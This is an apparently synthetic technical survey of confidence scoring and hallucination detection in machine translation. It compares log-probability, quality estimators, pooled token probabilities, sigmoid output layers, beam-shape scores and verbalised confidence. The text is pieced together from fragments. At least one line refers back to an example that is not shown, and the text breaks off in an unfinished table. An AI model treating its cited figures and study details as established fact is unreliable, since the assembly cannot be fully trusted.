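The two log-probability columns differ by a surprising amount. For computing, one model was usually more confident on the unfamiliar text, while the other was nearly always less confident. Training length may partly explain this, since Fomicheva and colleagues saw probability become less informative as training continued. But neither study varied the number of training steps, and the models may differ in other ways. A good result for one system therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for another, even with the same design and data.

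Log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.72 in the 2026 test, but a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentences also accepted 77% of unfamiliar ones. Hofmann and colleagues' new method, which learns which tokens to compare with the training data, still accepted 70% of the unfamiliar sentences.

A quality score that fails to flag unfamiliar text isn't always faulty. Legal text seems easy to miss in both tests, but it shares many words with the training data, and Ren and colleagues found that their system translated it very well, so flagging it would have wasted a translator's time.

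The direct test of quality used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and BLEURT, a neural metric similar to COMET. On text like the training data, log-probability correlated with quality at 0.309 and the distance measure at only 0.147. Log-probability became less informative as the input moved further from the training data. Over all the texts together its correlation was 0.286, and adding a sentence's rank by distance to its rank by log-probability raised this to 0.361. The combined score works better than either measure alone because a sentence can be risky when the model assigns its translation a low probability or when it is unlike the training data.

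### Unfamiliar input for language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a language-model translator's confidence when it is given the wrong source language. Dutch would be a poor choice for such a test, because many of these models translate it well. Hofmann and colleagues point out that unfamiliar input is hard even to define for a large language model, because its training data are extremely broad and often secret, and its training has several stages.

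Some text is still difficult for current models. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested general-purpose models on the Greek of Galen, the ancient physician. Quality averaged 95.2 on a work that already had modern translations, with 5 critical errors in 30 translations, but 79.9 on a work that had none, with 57 critical errors. Most of the difference came from two passages full of pharmacological terms, and every model failed badly on them. The models translated the other passages nearly as well as those from the first work. A drop in average confidence would be of little use to a reader, who needs a warning on those two passages.

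Estimators trained on human ratings can also have trouble with text unlike their training data. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* compared one such estimator, COMET Kiwi, with a confidence score that comes from an extra output layer on the translation model and needs no human ratings. COMET Kiwi was better at scoring other systems' translations on general test sets, which resemble its training data. The extra layer was generally better on biomedical translations.

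## Sequence probability as a detector of hallucinated translations

The system that received Dutch produced nonsense because it had never been trained on the language. Translation systems also occasionally hallucinate when given ordinary sentences in a language they were trained on, producing text whose content is detached from the source. These hallucinations often read well, so a user who can't read the source may not notice them. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared ten ways of detecting them in German-English translation. Mean log-probability per token was the best of the methods that work without a human translation.

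The comparison tests how well the score ranks translations of different sentences, and in particular whether it ranks the worst ones lowest. It doesn't test calibration.

### Finding 294 hallucinations

Earlier researchers had often provoked hallucinations by corrupting the input or the training data, but Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to study those that occur naturally. They trained a standard Transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and translated the remaining third with a beam size of 5. After they filtered out badly matched pairs, about 1.3 million sentences remained.

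Previous studies had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2%, so a random sample would have contained very few hallucinations. The researchers therefore used the detectors to choose translations for checking. For each detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and sampled another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators checked the resulting 3,415 translations and judged 2,048 to be correct, 1,073 to have ordinary errors, such as a wrong name or missing content, and 294 to be hallucinations.

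In 118 of the hallucinations, nothing in the translation matched the source. For example, an invitation to open the hotel windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly but not fully detached from the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel near Stockholm's station. The other 86 were oscillatory, meaning they wrongly repeated words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

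This way of choosing translations affects every detection figure below. Each correct translation in the set had been flagged as suspicious by at least one detector, so false alarms should be less common on ordinary text. The set also excludes any hallucination that all ten detectors missed, so it doesn't show how many of those there are.

### Log-probability against purpose-built detectors

Two of the ten detectors compare the output with a human translation, which users don't normally have. Log-probability performed about as well as COMET, the better of the two, although it requires no computation beyond producing the translation.

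Several methods designed to detect hallucinations did much worse. A rule based on repeated four-word phrases found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory outputs, with no false alarms. Another rule, which flags outputs that the system gives for several different sources, flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. Measuring how much of the source the decoder's attention ignored worked fairly well, but log-probability caught nearly all of the same hallucinations.

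Dropout was also less useful here than it had been for Dutch. The researchers compared each translation with ten produced under dropout, and low similarity was a reasonably good sign of hallucination. But log-probability detected more of the hallucinations, which agrees with the earlier evidence that it is hard to outperform on familiar input.

Surprisingly, COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation, was good at finding ordinary errors but missed almost all of the fully detached outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too few very bad translations. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) tested CometKiwi, a newer estimator whose training data did include hallucinations. On the same translations, AUROC was 0.702 for COMET-QE, 0.834 for log-probability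 and 0.870 for CometKiwi. Whether log-probability outperformed a quality estimator therefore depended on the estimator.

### Why a weak quality score can catch the worst errors

A score can be poor at separating good translations from fairly good ones and still detect most hallucinations. Suppose good translations have an average score of −0.4, fairly good ones −0.5 and hallucinated ones −0.9. Scores also vary within each group because sentences differ in length, difficulty and the number of acceptable wordings. Suppose this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A good translation then scores higher than a fairly good one only 64% of the time, but higher than a hallucinated one 96% of the time. The variation is the same in both comparisons, but the difference in average scores is five times as large in the second.

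Detached outputs probably score so low because the source supports none of their content. If the source sentence is about windows, for example, and the output begins with "The staff", the model should assign low probabilities to at least those opening words.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, plotted log-probability for each group of translations in the same data set. Ordinary errors had much the same distribution as correct translations. The scores of strongly detached outputs had two peaks, with some scores similar to those of full hallucinations and others similar to those of ordinary errors.

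### Which hallucinations escape

The optimal transport study by Guerreiro and colleagues reports results separately for each kind of hallucination. The last column shows the false positive rate when log-probability is used to catch 90% of each kind.

| Kind | Number | AUROC | Other translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 0.956 | 4.6% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 0.802 | 65.4% |
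| Oscillatory | 86 | 0.711 | 73.0% |
| All hallucinations | 294 | 0.834 | 59.0% |

Log-probability is a good detector only of output that is fully detached from the source. It can miss oscillation, where the model repeats a phrase, because repetition is easy to predict. Once a model has written "the name of aporia" twice, it may assign a high probability to writing it a third time, which raises the average. Milder cases contain only one bad word, as in "unmistakable in design and design", which has little effect on the average.

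Inconsistent labels may explain some of the difficulty with strongly detached outputs. The translators agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were fully detached or oscillatory, with kappa values of 0.89 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For strongly detached outputs, kappa was only 0.45.

Memorised text might seem especially likely to escape detection, since a model should be confident about sentences it has memorised. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) links hallucinations that appear when the input is altered to memorised training examples, but traces natural hallucinations to noise in the training data. In the German-English data, the 118 fully detached outputs included only 44 different translations. Four of these were exact copies of training sentences, and the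 others contained long stretches that were common in the training data.

Yet log-probability is best at detecting fully detached outputs. Memorised wording therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, perhaps because the score also depends on how well the wording fits the source. Copies of the source sentence are a likely exception, since they can have very high probabilities.

The figure of 0.956 is also less reliable because there are few distinct outputs, so the same stock sentences are counted many times. A system that repeats different stock sentences might give a different result.

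### Source contribution and sentence similarity

Dale and colleagues looked for better signals, first inside the translation model. They used ALTI+, which splits the vectors in each Transformer layer into contributions from individual input tokens to estimate how much each output token depends on the source and how much on the earlier output. The detection score is the source's share, averaged over the output tokens. A low score suggests that the model was continuing its own text and relying little on the source.

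They also tested two external models. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into vectors, and the similarity between the source and translation vectors shows whether the two sentences have similar meanings. The other, labelled XNLI in the table, estimates the probability that the source implies the translation and the probability that the translation implies the source. The score is the product of these two probabilities.

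Precision here is the share of flagged translations that really are hallucinations, at a threshold that catches 90% of them.

| Detector | AUROC, all | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
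| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

Dale and colleagues counted 323 hallucinations in the data set instead of 294, which may partly explain why their log-probability figures differ slightly. By their count, flagging every translation would give a precision of 9.5%. Log-probability does only a little better, with a precision of 13.9% when it has to catch 90% of all hallucinations. ALTI+ had more than twice the precision of log-probability for fully detached outputs, without using another model. LaBSE and XNLI were clearly better for hallucinations of all kinds.

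These rankings come from one system and one language pair, and they changed when the test covered more languages. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, had professional translators label output from a version of NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions. Averaged over all 18, log-probability was more reliable than ALTI+ or LaBSE. Most external models did much worse for languages with little training data, such as Kashmiri and Yoruba, and XNLI fell almost to chance. A newer similarity model, BLASER 2.0-QE, matched the best detectors for widely used languages and outperformed them for the others. Log-probability may therefore be a better choice for less common languages than the German-English table suggests, unless a similarity model covers the language well.

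### Fifty false alarms for each hallucination

Because hallucinations are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 sentence in 1,000 is a hallucination, and that a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of other sentences. In 100,000 sentences, it would catch 80 hallucinations, miss 20, and raise 4,995 false alarms. Only about 1.6% of its warnings would be right, and a translator would have to check 5,075 sentences to find the 80 hallucinations.

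AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. If 10 of every 10,000 translations were fully detached, then at the error rates from the optimal transport study, log-probability would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 460 other translations. LaBSE wrongly flagged 0.5% of other translations at the same setting, so it would raise about 50 false alarms. Both false-alarm counts are probably too high for ordinary text, since the error rates come from translations that already looked suspicious.

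A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues flagged only the worst-scoring 0.4% of translations. They sampled 200 translations from their data set that log-probability had flagged at this threshold, and 33% were correct. Most of the flagged translations therefore had a real fault, though often not a hallucination. The threshold is also easy to set, since 10,000 sentences gave nearly the same value as the full collection.

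False alarms matter less if a warning triggers an automatic second attempt instead of a human check. For each of the 200 flagged translations, the researchers generated ten alternatives with dropout and used COMET-QE to choose one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Almost all the translations that had been correct stayed correct. The model could therefore translate most of these sentences properly, and its initial errors were largely due to chance. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair.

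The same experiment includes a small test of how well log-probability ranks alternative translations of one sentence. Using log-probability instead of COMET-QE to select from the ten alternatives gave somewhat fewer correct translations and more hallucinations. COMET-QE was therefore better than log-probability at selecting replacements for hallucinations, even though it was very poor at detecting them.

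### Newer systems and language models

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke compared log-probability with other detectors for Sinhala-English in *Fact over Fiction* (October 2026). They made artificial hallucinations by editing correct English translations, for example by changing a name or number or replacing a word with its opposite. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.880 and LaBSE 0.882, while a detector trained on such edits reached 0.972. When they combined the three signals, the best weighting gave log-probability zero weight.

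This test doesn't show how well the trained detector would work on real hallucinations, because the detector had learned from the same kinds of edits that appeared in the test. In the German-English comparison, where the hallucinations were natural, a detector trained on artificial errors was among the worst. The test may also overstate how well log-probability works, because the translation model scored edited text it had not produced. Beam search selects output for its high probability, so a model's own mistakes should be harder to detect. The score was the sum of the log-probabilities, so length also affected it.

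Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detectors on real output from eight translation systems. Of each system's 1,485 translations, the trained detector flagged 22 to 97 that looked normal by both log-probability and LaBSE. These could be confident hallucinations, but nobody checked them, and the detector is known to flag harmless synonyms.

All eight systems were conventional translation models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared log-probability with other detectors on hallucinated translations from large language models, so it is unknown whether the ranking holds for those models. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, relied on BLASER 2.0-QE to find the hallucinations it used for training.

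There are reasons to expect log-probability to do worse. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, examined unwanted additions in commercial translation with language models. Some outputs were refusals or explanations, completely detached from the source but possibly very probable for a model trained to write them. Others were good translations with a few extra words. One added "of North Korea" to a sentence about a nuclear and missile programme, although the source named no country.

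An average can hide a few doubtful words, as it did in the bad Estonian translation. If 2 of 20 tokens are invented words with a probability of 0.3 and the rest have 0.9, the mean log-probability is −0.22, which is still normal for a good translation. Other detectors also made many errors. A program that looks for words with no counterpart in the source found 17 of 22 small additions but raised 59 false alarms. Three of the false alarms were helpful clarifications that a human translator might make.

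Reading the probabilities token by token might help. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a small network on the log-probabilities that a language model gives its 20 most likely tokens at each step. The network matched or outperformed a text-based hallucination detector about 30 times its size. A text classifier trained on the same data did worse, which suggests that the useful information was in the probabilities. The tests covered factual and logical errors in general, not translation.

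## Language models: low probability where several words are right

A low probability can be a sign of hallucination, but a good translation can also get one because there were other good ways to write it. Since 2025, language model researchers have tried to correct the probabilities for this, or to avoid the problem by prompting the model to state its confidence.

### How synonyms lower a good translation's score

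Suppose a model is translating "Ich werde anfangen" into English. After "I will", it gives "begin" a probability of 0.45 and "start" a probability of 0.40. Together, these two correct words have a probability of 0.85, but whichever one the model picks has a probability below 0.5.

Several such steps can give a good translation a lower score than one with an obvious error. A ten-token translation with four choices like this one and six obvious tokens at 0.95 has a probability of 0.45⁴ × 0.95⁶, or 0.030, and a mean log-probability of −0.35. A translation with nine obvious tokens and one plainly wrong word at 0.10 has a probability of 0.063 and a mean of −0.28, so it scores higher with or without length normalisation. If no choice affects the later probabilities, the 16 good wordings of the first translation have a total probability of 0.38, but the score of a single output doesn't show this.

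Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, call this underconfidence. They point out that if k words are right at some step, they can't all have a probability above 1/k. As with whole translations, the model may still be calibrated in the strict sense. A probability of 0.45 for "begin" can match how often translators write it and still be too low as the probability that the word is acceptable. Ott and colleagues' 2018 models had a different fault, since they also gave too much probability to bad wordings.

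### Pooling the probability of the likely words

Dinh and Niehues show the problem using Whisper, a speech model, to translate a Vietnamese recording into English. Whisper correctly wrote "elephants" and gave it a high probability. Where it should have written "giraffes", it gave every candidate a low probability and wrote "raccoons". But the probabilities were also low after "Some animals", because the probability was split among a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been fine.

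They then compared translation with transcription, where only one output is right. In transcription, most of the chosen tokens had probabilities close to 1, while in translation the probabilities were much more spread out. Two Vietnamese speakers with degrees taught in English checked the most likely tokens in 50 samples and accepted 89% of those for translation.

The remedy, which Dinh and Niehues first called dominant mass probability and later boosted model probability, works in four steps:

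1. Sort the next-token probabilities from highest to lowest.
2. Find every place where the probability falls by more than 30% of the higher value and by more than 0.005.
3. Cut the list at the last such fall. The tokens above the cut are "dominant".
4. If the chosen token is dominant, its score is the total probability of all the dominant tokens. Otherwise its score is its own probability.

A sentence's score is the average of its token scores. In the example, the drop from 0.45 to 0.40 is only 11%, too small to count as the cutoff. If every other word has a probability below 0.005, the cutoff comes after "start", and "begin" scores 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The good translation then averages 0.91. If the faulty translation's wrong word came from a flat distribution with no dominant tokens, that translation averages 0.87, so the good one now ranks higher.

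The experiments test how well the score ranks translations of different sentences. The table gives the score's correlations with xCOMET, a neural metric that compares the output with a human translation. DeltaLM and NLLB are conventional translation models, and Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised for translation.

| Model and direction | Plain probability | Entropy | Pooled probability |
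|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, speech in four languages to English (average) | 0.143 | 0.366 | 0.386 |
| DeltaLM, English-German | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.319 |
| DeltaLM, Chinese-English | 0.253 | 0.082 | 0.688 |
| NLLB, English-German | 0.141 | 0.480 | 0.525 |
| NLLB, Chinese-English | 0.182 | 0.211 | 0.289 |
| Tower, English-German | 0.158 | 0.399 | 0.414 |
| Tower, Chinese-English | 0.005 | 0.232 | 0.240 |

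Dinh and Niehues also tested summarisation, school mathematics and university exam questions, using Bloomz and two Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. The pooled score did much worse there, with an average correlation of about 0.12, although the average for plain probability was only 0.01. Over all 19 tests, pooling raised the average correlation from 0.083 to 0.268, a gain of 0.185, which is slightly less than the 0.194 in the paper's abstract.

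### How much of the gain comes from pooling?

Pooling probably doesn't account for most of the improvement over the plain baseline. The first version of the paper defines that baseline as the product of the token probabilities, whereas the pooled score is an average. The baseline figures for Whisper are identical in both versions, so the final paper evidently kept the product. A product penalises long sentences, so some of the improvement must come from correcting for length, which an ordinary mean also does.

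The tests on single words avoid the problem, because there is nothing to multiply or average. Dinh and Niehues used the Matthews correlation to measure agreement with expert word labels that Yang, Meng and colleagues had collected. The correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over two language pairs, pooling raised it modestly, from 0.147 to 0.164 with NLLB, from 0.120 to 0.154 with an older multilingual model, and from 0.159 to 0.189 with the systems that had produced the translations.

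Entropy is a fairer comparison for whole sentences because it is also an average. On translation, the pooled score averages 0.402 and entropy averages 0.304, but more than half of that gap comes from DeltaLM's Chinese-English result. Without that result, the averages are 0.370 and 0.328.

Dinh and Niehues suggest that pooling beats entropy because the pooled score depends on which token the model chose. That can't explain the results for NLLB and Tower, which used greedy search. Greedy search always chooses the most probable token, which is always above the cut, so the pooled score depends only on the shape of the distribution. In effect, it measures how little probability is left in the tail of unlikely tokens.

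Averaging may not be the best way to combine the token scores either, because the mean can hide a single doubtful word. On development data, the lowest pooled score in a sentence correlated with quality at 0.370, compared with 0.314 for the mean.

The results are less encouraging when measured against human ratings than against xCOMET. Dinh and Niehues used NLLB to score English-German translations that other systems had produced for a 2022 competition. For the lowest-rated system, pooling raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.061 to 0.384, not far below the 0.453 of the trained estimator COMET Kiwi. For the best system, pooling raised the correlation only from 0.068 to 0.129, while COMET Kiwi reached 0.202.

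### When pooling misleads

The method groups words by probability and ignores their meaning. Adding up the probabilities of the grouped words is right when they are synonyms, but when they contradict each other, the total hides uncertainty that a user needs to know about.

The German word *Billion*, for example, means a trillion. A model that gives "billion" 0.50 and "trillion" 0.40 treats them as almost equally likely, although they differ by a factor of a thousand, and either would get a pooled score of 0.90. The same happens when a language such as Finnish uses one pronoun for both sexes and the model gives "he" 0.48 and "she" 0.44. If the context shows that the person is a woman, "he" is wrong but still scores 0.92. Dinh and Niehues didn't test such cases separately. Their annotators rejected 11% of the dominant tokens in translation, so contradictory alternatives can't be common, but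 mistakes in names, numbers and pronouns are the easiest to overlook.

In an example from *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, a customer praises a product's "gute Verarbeitung". Tower gave "processing" a probability of 0.57 and "workmanship" 0.30. The paper lists both as valid, but "processing" is a bad translation in this context. Pooling the probabilities of the words listed as valid would give "processing" a score of at least 0.87.

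The cutting rule adds a smaller risk. Because it uses the last large fall in probability, not the first, it can admit improbable words. Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02, and all others have less than 0.005. Every fall counts as large, so the fourth word is treated as dominant and scores 0.95 despite its probability of 0.02. Greedy search would never choose that word, but the problem could arise when a model scores someone else's translation.

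Pooling also makes confidence scores less reliable for very weak models. The smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains, cars and other transport as "There we have it." After "There we", it gave most of the probability to "are", "have" and "go". These words are likely to follow in English and have nothing to do with the source, but pooling adds their probabilities into a high confidence score. Dinh and Niehues recommend using a stronger model to score a weak one's output.

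A better solution would compare the words' meanings. *Sigmoid Head* describes one such method by Fadeeva and colleagues (2024). They identify which alternatives to the chosen word are synonyms and which contradict it, then recompute the word's score using only those tokens.

### Scoring each word independently

In *Sigmoid Head* (January 2026), Dinh and Niehues try to stop words from lowering each other's scores. They add a second output layer that uses a sigmoid function instead of softmax. It scores each token separately, so "begin" and "start" can both get 0.95. The original model still writes the translation, and its weights don't change.

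Replacing the function isn't enough, because the training data still treat one word as right and all others as wrong. Suppose that at the same point in a sentence, a word serves as the correct answer a times and as a wrong answer b times. The training loss is lowest when its score is

a / (a + b)

If half the translators write "begin" and half write "start", and each word counts as wrong whenever the other is the reference, both words score 0.5. The sigmoid layer would have learned the same underconfidence. If "start" never counts as wrong when the reference is "begin", b is 0 and the score for "start" can approach 1.

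The choice of wrong answers therefore matters most. At each step, the training uses the reference token as the positive example and ten other tokens as negative ones:

loss = −log p(reference) − Σ log(1 − p(negative token))

Dinh and Niehues draw the ten tokens mainly by their frequency in the training data. Otherwise, common words would appear much more often as right answers than as wrong ones, and would score highly everywhere. They also exclude all dominant tokens, which they find with the same cutting rule as before.

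Excluding dominant tokens, the likely alternatives, raised DeltaLM's correlation with quality on a 2022 test set from 0.209 with sampling by frequency alone to 0.508. For a small Transformer, the correlation rose from 0.521 to 0.588. Drawing the ten words at random gave only 0.163 for the Transformer, because most random words are obviously wrong and the layer learns little from them. Its scores were then close to 1 for both good and bad translations.

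The table compares the new layer with the other scores. The quality ratings come from xCOMET for the models' own translations and from people for the last two rows. Figures that cover several language pairs are averages.

| What was scored | Plain probability | Pooled | Sigmoid layer | COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer, own output, English-German | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.586 | 0.722 |
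| DeltaLM, own output, English-German | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.515 | 0.634 |
| Tower, own output, nine pairs | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.482 | 0.560 |
| OLMo, own output, two pairs | 0.202 | 0.453 | 0.639 | 0.601 |
| Tower scoring other systems, four pairs | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Tower scoring other systems, biomedical, seven pairs | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

The sigmoid layer ranks translations much better than the product of token probabilities everywhere, though that product is again a weak baseline. The sigmoid layer's lead over pooling is large for three of the models and small for Tower, where pooling did better for Spanish and Korean. COMET Kiwi belongs to the same family as xCOMET, which probably inflates its scores in the first four rows.

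In one case, Tower's plain probability for "Brief note on the press – Friday" was 0.02, because the probability for the opening word was split among "Short" (0.40), "A" (0.34) and "Brief" (0.19). The sigmoid layer gave the sentence 0.99, and its human rating was 0.98.

It is less clear whether the new scores are calibrated. On single words, DeltaLM's average loss fell from 1.362 with plain probability to 0.329 with the sigmoid layer, where 0 is perfect. But experts had marked only about 10% of this collection's English-German words as wrong, so a program that gave every word a score of 0.90 would have a loss of about 0.32. The improvement shows that the scores are no longer far too low, which is useful, but it is poor evidence that they separate right words from wrong ones.

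Like pooling, the layer can also miss wrong words to which the model gives high probability. If the reference has "trillion" and the model rates "billion" as likely, training excludes "billion" from the negative examples, so the layer doesn't learn at that point that "billion" is wrong.

The method suits developers better than users because it requires the model's weights and suitable training data. The experiments reused the data from each model's last training stage. The extra layer made Tower only 1.9% larger but DeltaLM 31% larger, because DeltaLM is modest in size but has a large vocabulary.

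### The shape of the beam distribution

Synonyms also compete at the level of whole sentences. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, therefore ignore the absolute probability of the top output and look at how probability falls across the 100 outputs of a wide beam search. They propose two scores:

ratio = P(best output) / P(k-th output)

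tail thinness = Σ P(output)², after rescaling the 100 probabilities to sum to 1

The ratio is high if the model gives its best output a much higher probability than an average one. Flores and colleagues chose k on held-out data, and for translation it was usually 99. If a sentence has 16 good wordings, all 16 can be about equally probable without lowering the ratio, because the best output is compared with a much worse one. But a long sentence may have more than 100 good wordings, and then the ratio falls towards 1 however good they are.

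Tail thinness handles this problem less well than intended, because the score still falls as the number of good translations grows. It is 1 when one output has all the probability, 0.5 when two outputs share it equally, and 0.06 when 16 do. The score only stays above the minimum of 0.01, which a model gets when it gives all 100 outputs equal probability.

Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BART and Flan-T5, for each task. They measured how well each score ranked outputs for different inputs, using BLEU to measure translation quality. The table gives rank correlations for translation between English and three other languages.

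| Model and language | Mean token probability | Best earlier method | Ratio | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Filipino | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.649 |
| BART, German | 0.028 | 0.512 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| BART, Russian | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Flan-T5, Filipino | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| Flan-T5, German | 0.370 | 0.462 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
| Flan-T5, Russian | 0.023 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.506 |

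With BART, the new scores were better in all three languages, often by a wide margin. With Flan-T5, they were slightly better for Russian but much worse for the other two languages, where even mean token probability did better. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The table reports absolute values of the correlations, so a score that ranked translations backwards would look just as good.

These models were weak at translation. The German models' additional training used about 2,000 sentence pairs, while ordinary systems use millions. Bad translations may be easier to recognise when many are very bad, so the large gains for BART might not carry over to a competent system.

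On other tasks, the two scores did best where the answer was short. For one or both models, they outperformed all earlier methods on two question-answering sets and on summaries of debate evidence, but not on three other summarisation sets, from news and Reddit. On CNN articles with BART, for example, dropout-based scores reached 0.295 and tail thinness 0.100.

The shape of the distribution does not reveal a confident mistake either. In one example, the source sentence said that you don't necessarily need a yacht in archipelagos and lakes. Flan-T5's Filipino translation said that archipelagos and land do not need a yacht, but the confidence was high. The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs a beam size of about 100 for each sentence.

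### Asking the model how sure it is

A language model can also output its confidence in words or numbers, which researchers call verbalised confidence. In principle, this avoids the competition between synonyms, because the model can rate both "begin" and "start" as certain. It also works with systems that don't provide their probabilities.

In the sigmoid experiments, Dinh and Niehues asked Tower and OLMo to rate their own English-German translations, and the ratings correlated with quality at only 0.293 for Tower and 0.093 for OLMo. In June 2026, Marashian and colleagues published a more detailed test with Aya23 and Llama3-70B, using the human error annotations behind the calibration results described earlier. The models had translated from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and the test covered 534 sentences per language.

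Marashian and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in five ways. In one, the model listed every uncertain passage. In the other four, it rated each word or each token in a separate request, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They didn't tell the model that the translation was its own, to avoid biasing it in the translation's favour.

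They tested how well each signal picks out wrong tokens, which is a form of ranking, and how well calibrated it is. Neither test evaluates whole translations. The first test uses F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. The results are averages over the five languages.

| Signal | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B |
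|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

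Stated confidence did about as well as token probability for Aya23 and somewhat better for Llama3-70B, but every method did poorly. An F1 of 0.17, for example, would mean that a user had missed half of the errors if only one flagged token in ten were wrong. The best way of asking for confidence depended on the model. Labels for words gave the highest F1 with Llama3-70B and the lowest with Aya23.

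Entropy's low calibration error is weak evidence that it can detect wrong tokens. The random baseline suggests that only about 4% to 6% of the tokens were wrong, so a score of 0.95 for every token would have an ECE close to zero without separating right tokens from wrong ones. Normalised entropy may be nearly as uniform, because the entropy at a typical step is tiny compared with the maximum for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens.

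The numbers the models generated were also coarse. All were multiples of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's word-level scores were multiples of 0.2.

Stated confidence and token probability were almost unrelated. The highest average rank correlation between them was 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. In one example, the Russian translation of "Plougheth mine feeldes" described the fields as being irrigated. The correct first word, "My", had a probability of only 0.086. The first piece of the wrong verb had a probability of 0.174, but the remaining pieces had about 0.9 each because they only completed a word the model had already begun. When asked for its confidence, the model gave the correct words its highest label and every piece of the wrong verb its lowest. Combining the two signals might work better than using either alone, since they are wrong in different cases, but Marashian and colleagues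 didn't try it.

Users of a closed system lose little by not having token probabilities, because asking the model for a list of doubtful passages takes one short request and found errors about as well. Asking about each word sometimes works better, but it takes roughly 6,000 to 12,600 prompt tokens per translation, compared with 120 to 210 for the list. The confidence numbers the model gives have large calibration errors, so they shouldn't be read as percentages.

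Marashian and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost, and both models they tested date from 2024. Asking the model to judge its own translations helped more with Llama3-70B than with the smaller Aya23. This might mean that stronger models judge their translations better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

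## Training a language model so that likelihood follows quality

In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) retrain a language model so that better translations of a sentence get higher probabilities. Retraining also improved the translations, whereas pooling word probabilities or asking a model for its confidence leaves them unchanged. In one test, the retrained model's log-probability predicted expert ratings better than the trained estimator CometKiwi did. But in a public competition later that year, a model trained in the same way came last of the eleven main entries at judging translations.

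The method that Wu and colleagues call calibration trains a model's likelihoods to correlate with quality, not to match its rate of correctness. They take this use of the term partly from the earlier sequence-likelihood calibration of Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), described in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*.

### Sixteen translations of each sentence

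The method has four steps:

1. Take 2,009 English sentences and sample 16 translations of each into every target language. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini produced them.
2. Score each translation with CometKiwi-XXL, a large quality-estimation model.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of each translation, which is its log-probability under the model in training.
4. Adjust the model so that the 16 log-likelihoods correlate with the 16 quality scores, while also raising the likelihood of the translation with the best score.

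For k translations of one sentence, with log-likelihoods zᵢ and quality scores qᵢ, the loss is

loss = −(1/k) × Σ [(zᵢ − mean of z)/σ_z] × [(qᵢ − mean of q)/σ_q] + supervised term

σ_z and σ_q are the standard deviations of the two sets of values. The first part is the Pearson correlation with its sign reversed, so its best possible value is −1. The supervised term is the ordinary training loss on the best-scoring translation.

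Here are three invented candidates, each 20 tokens long.

| Candidate | Quality | Log-likelihood before training | Log-likelihood after training |
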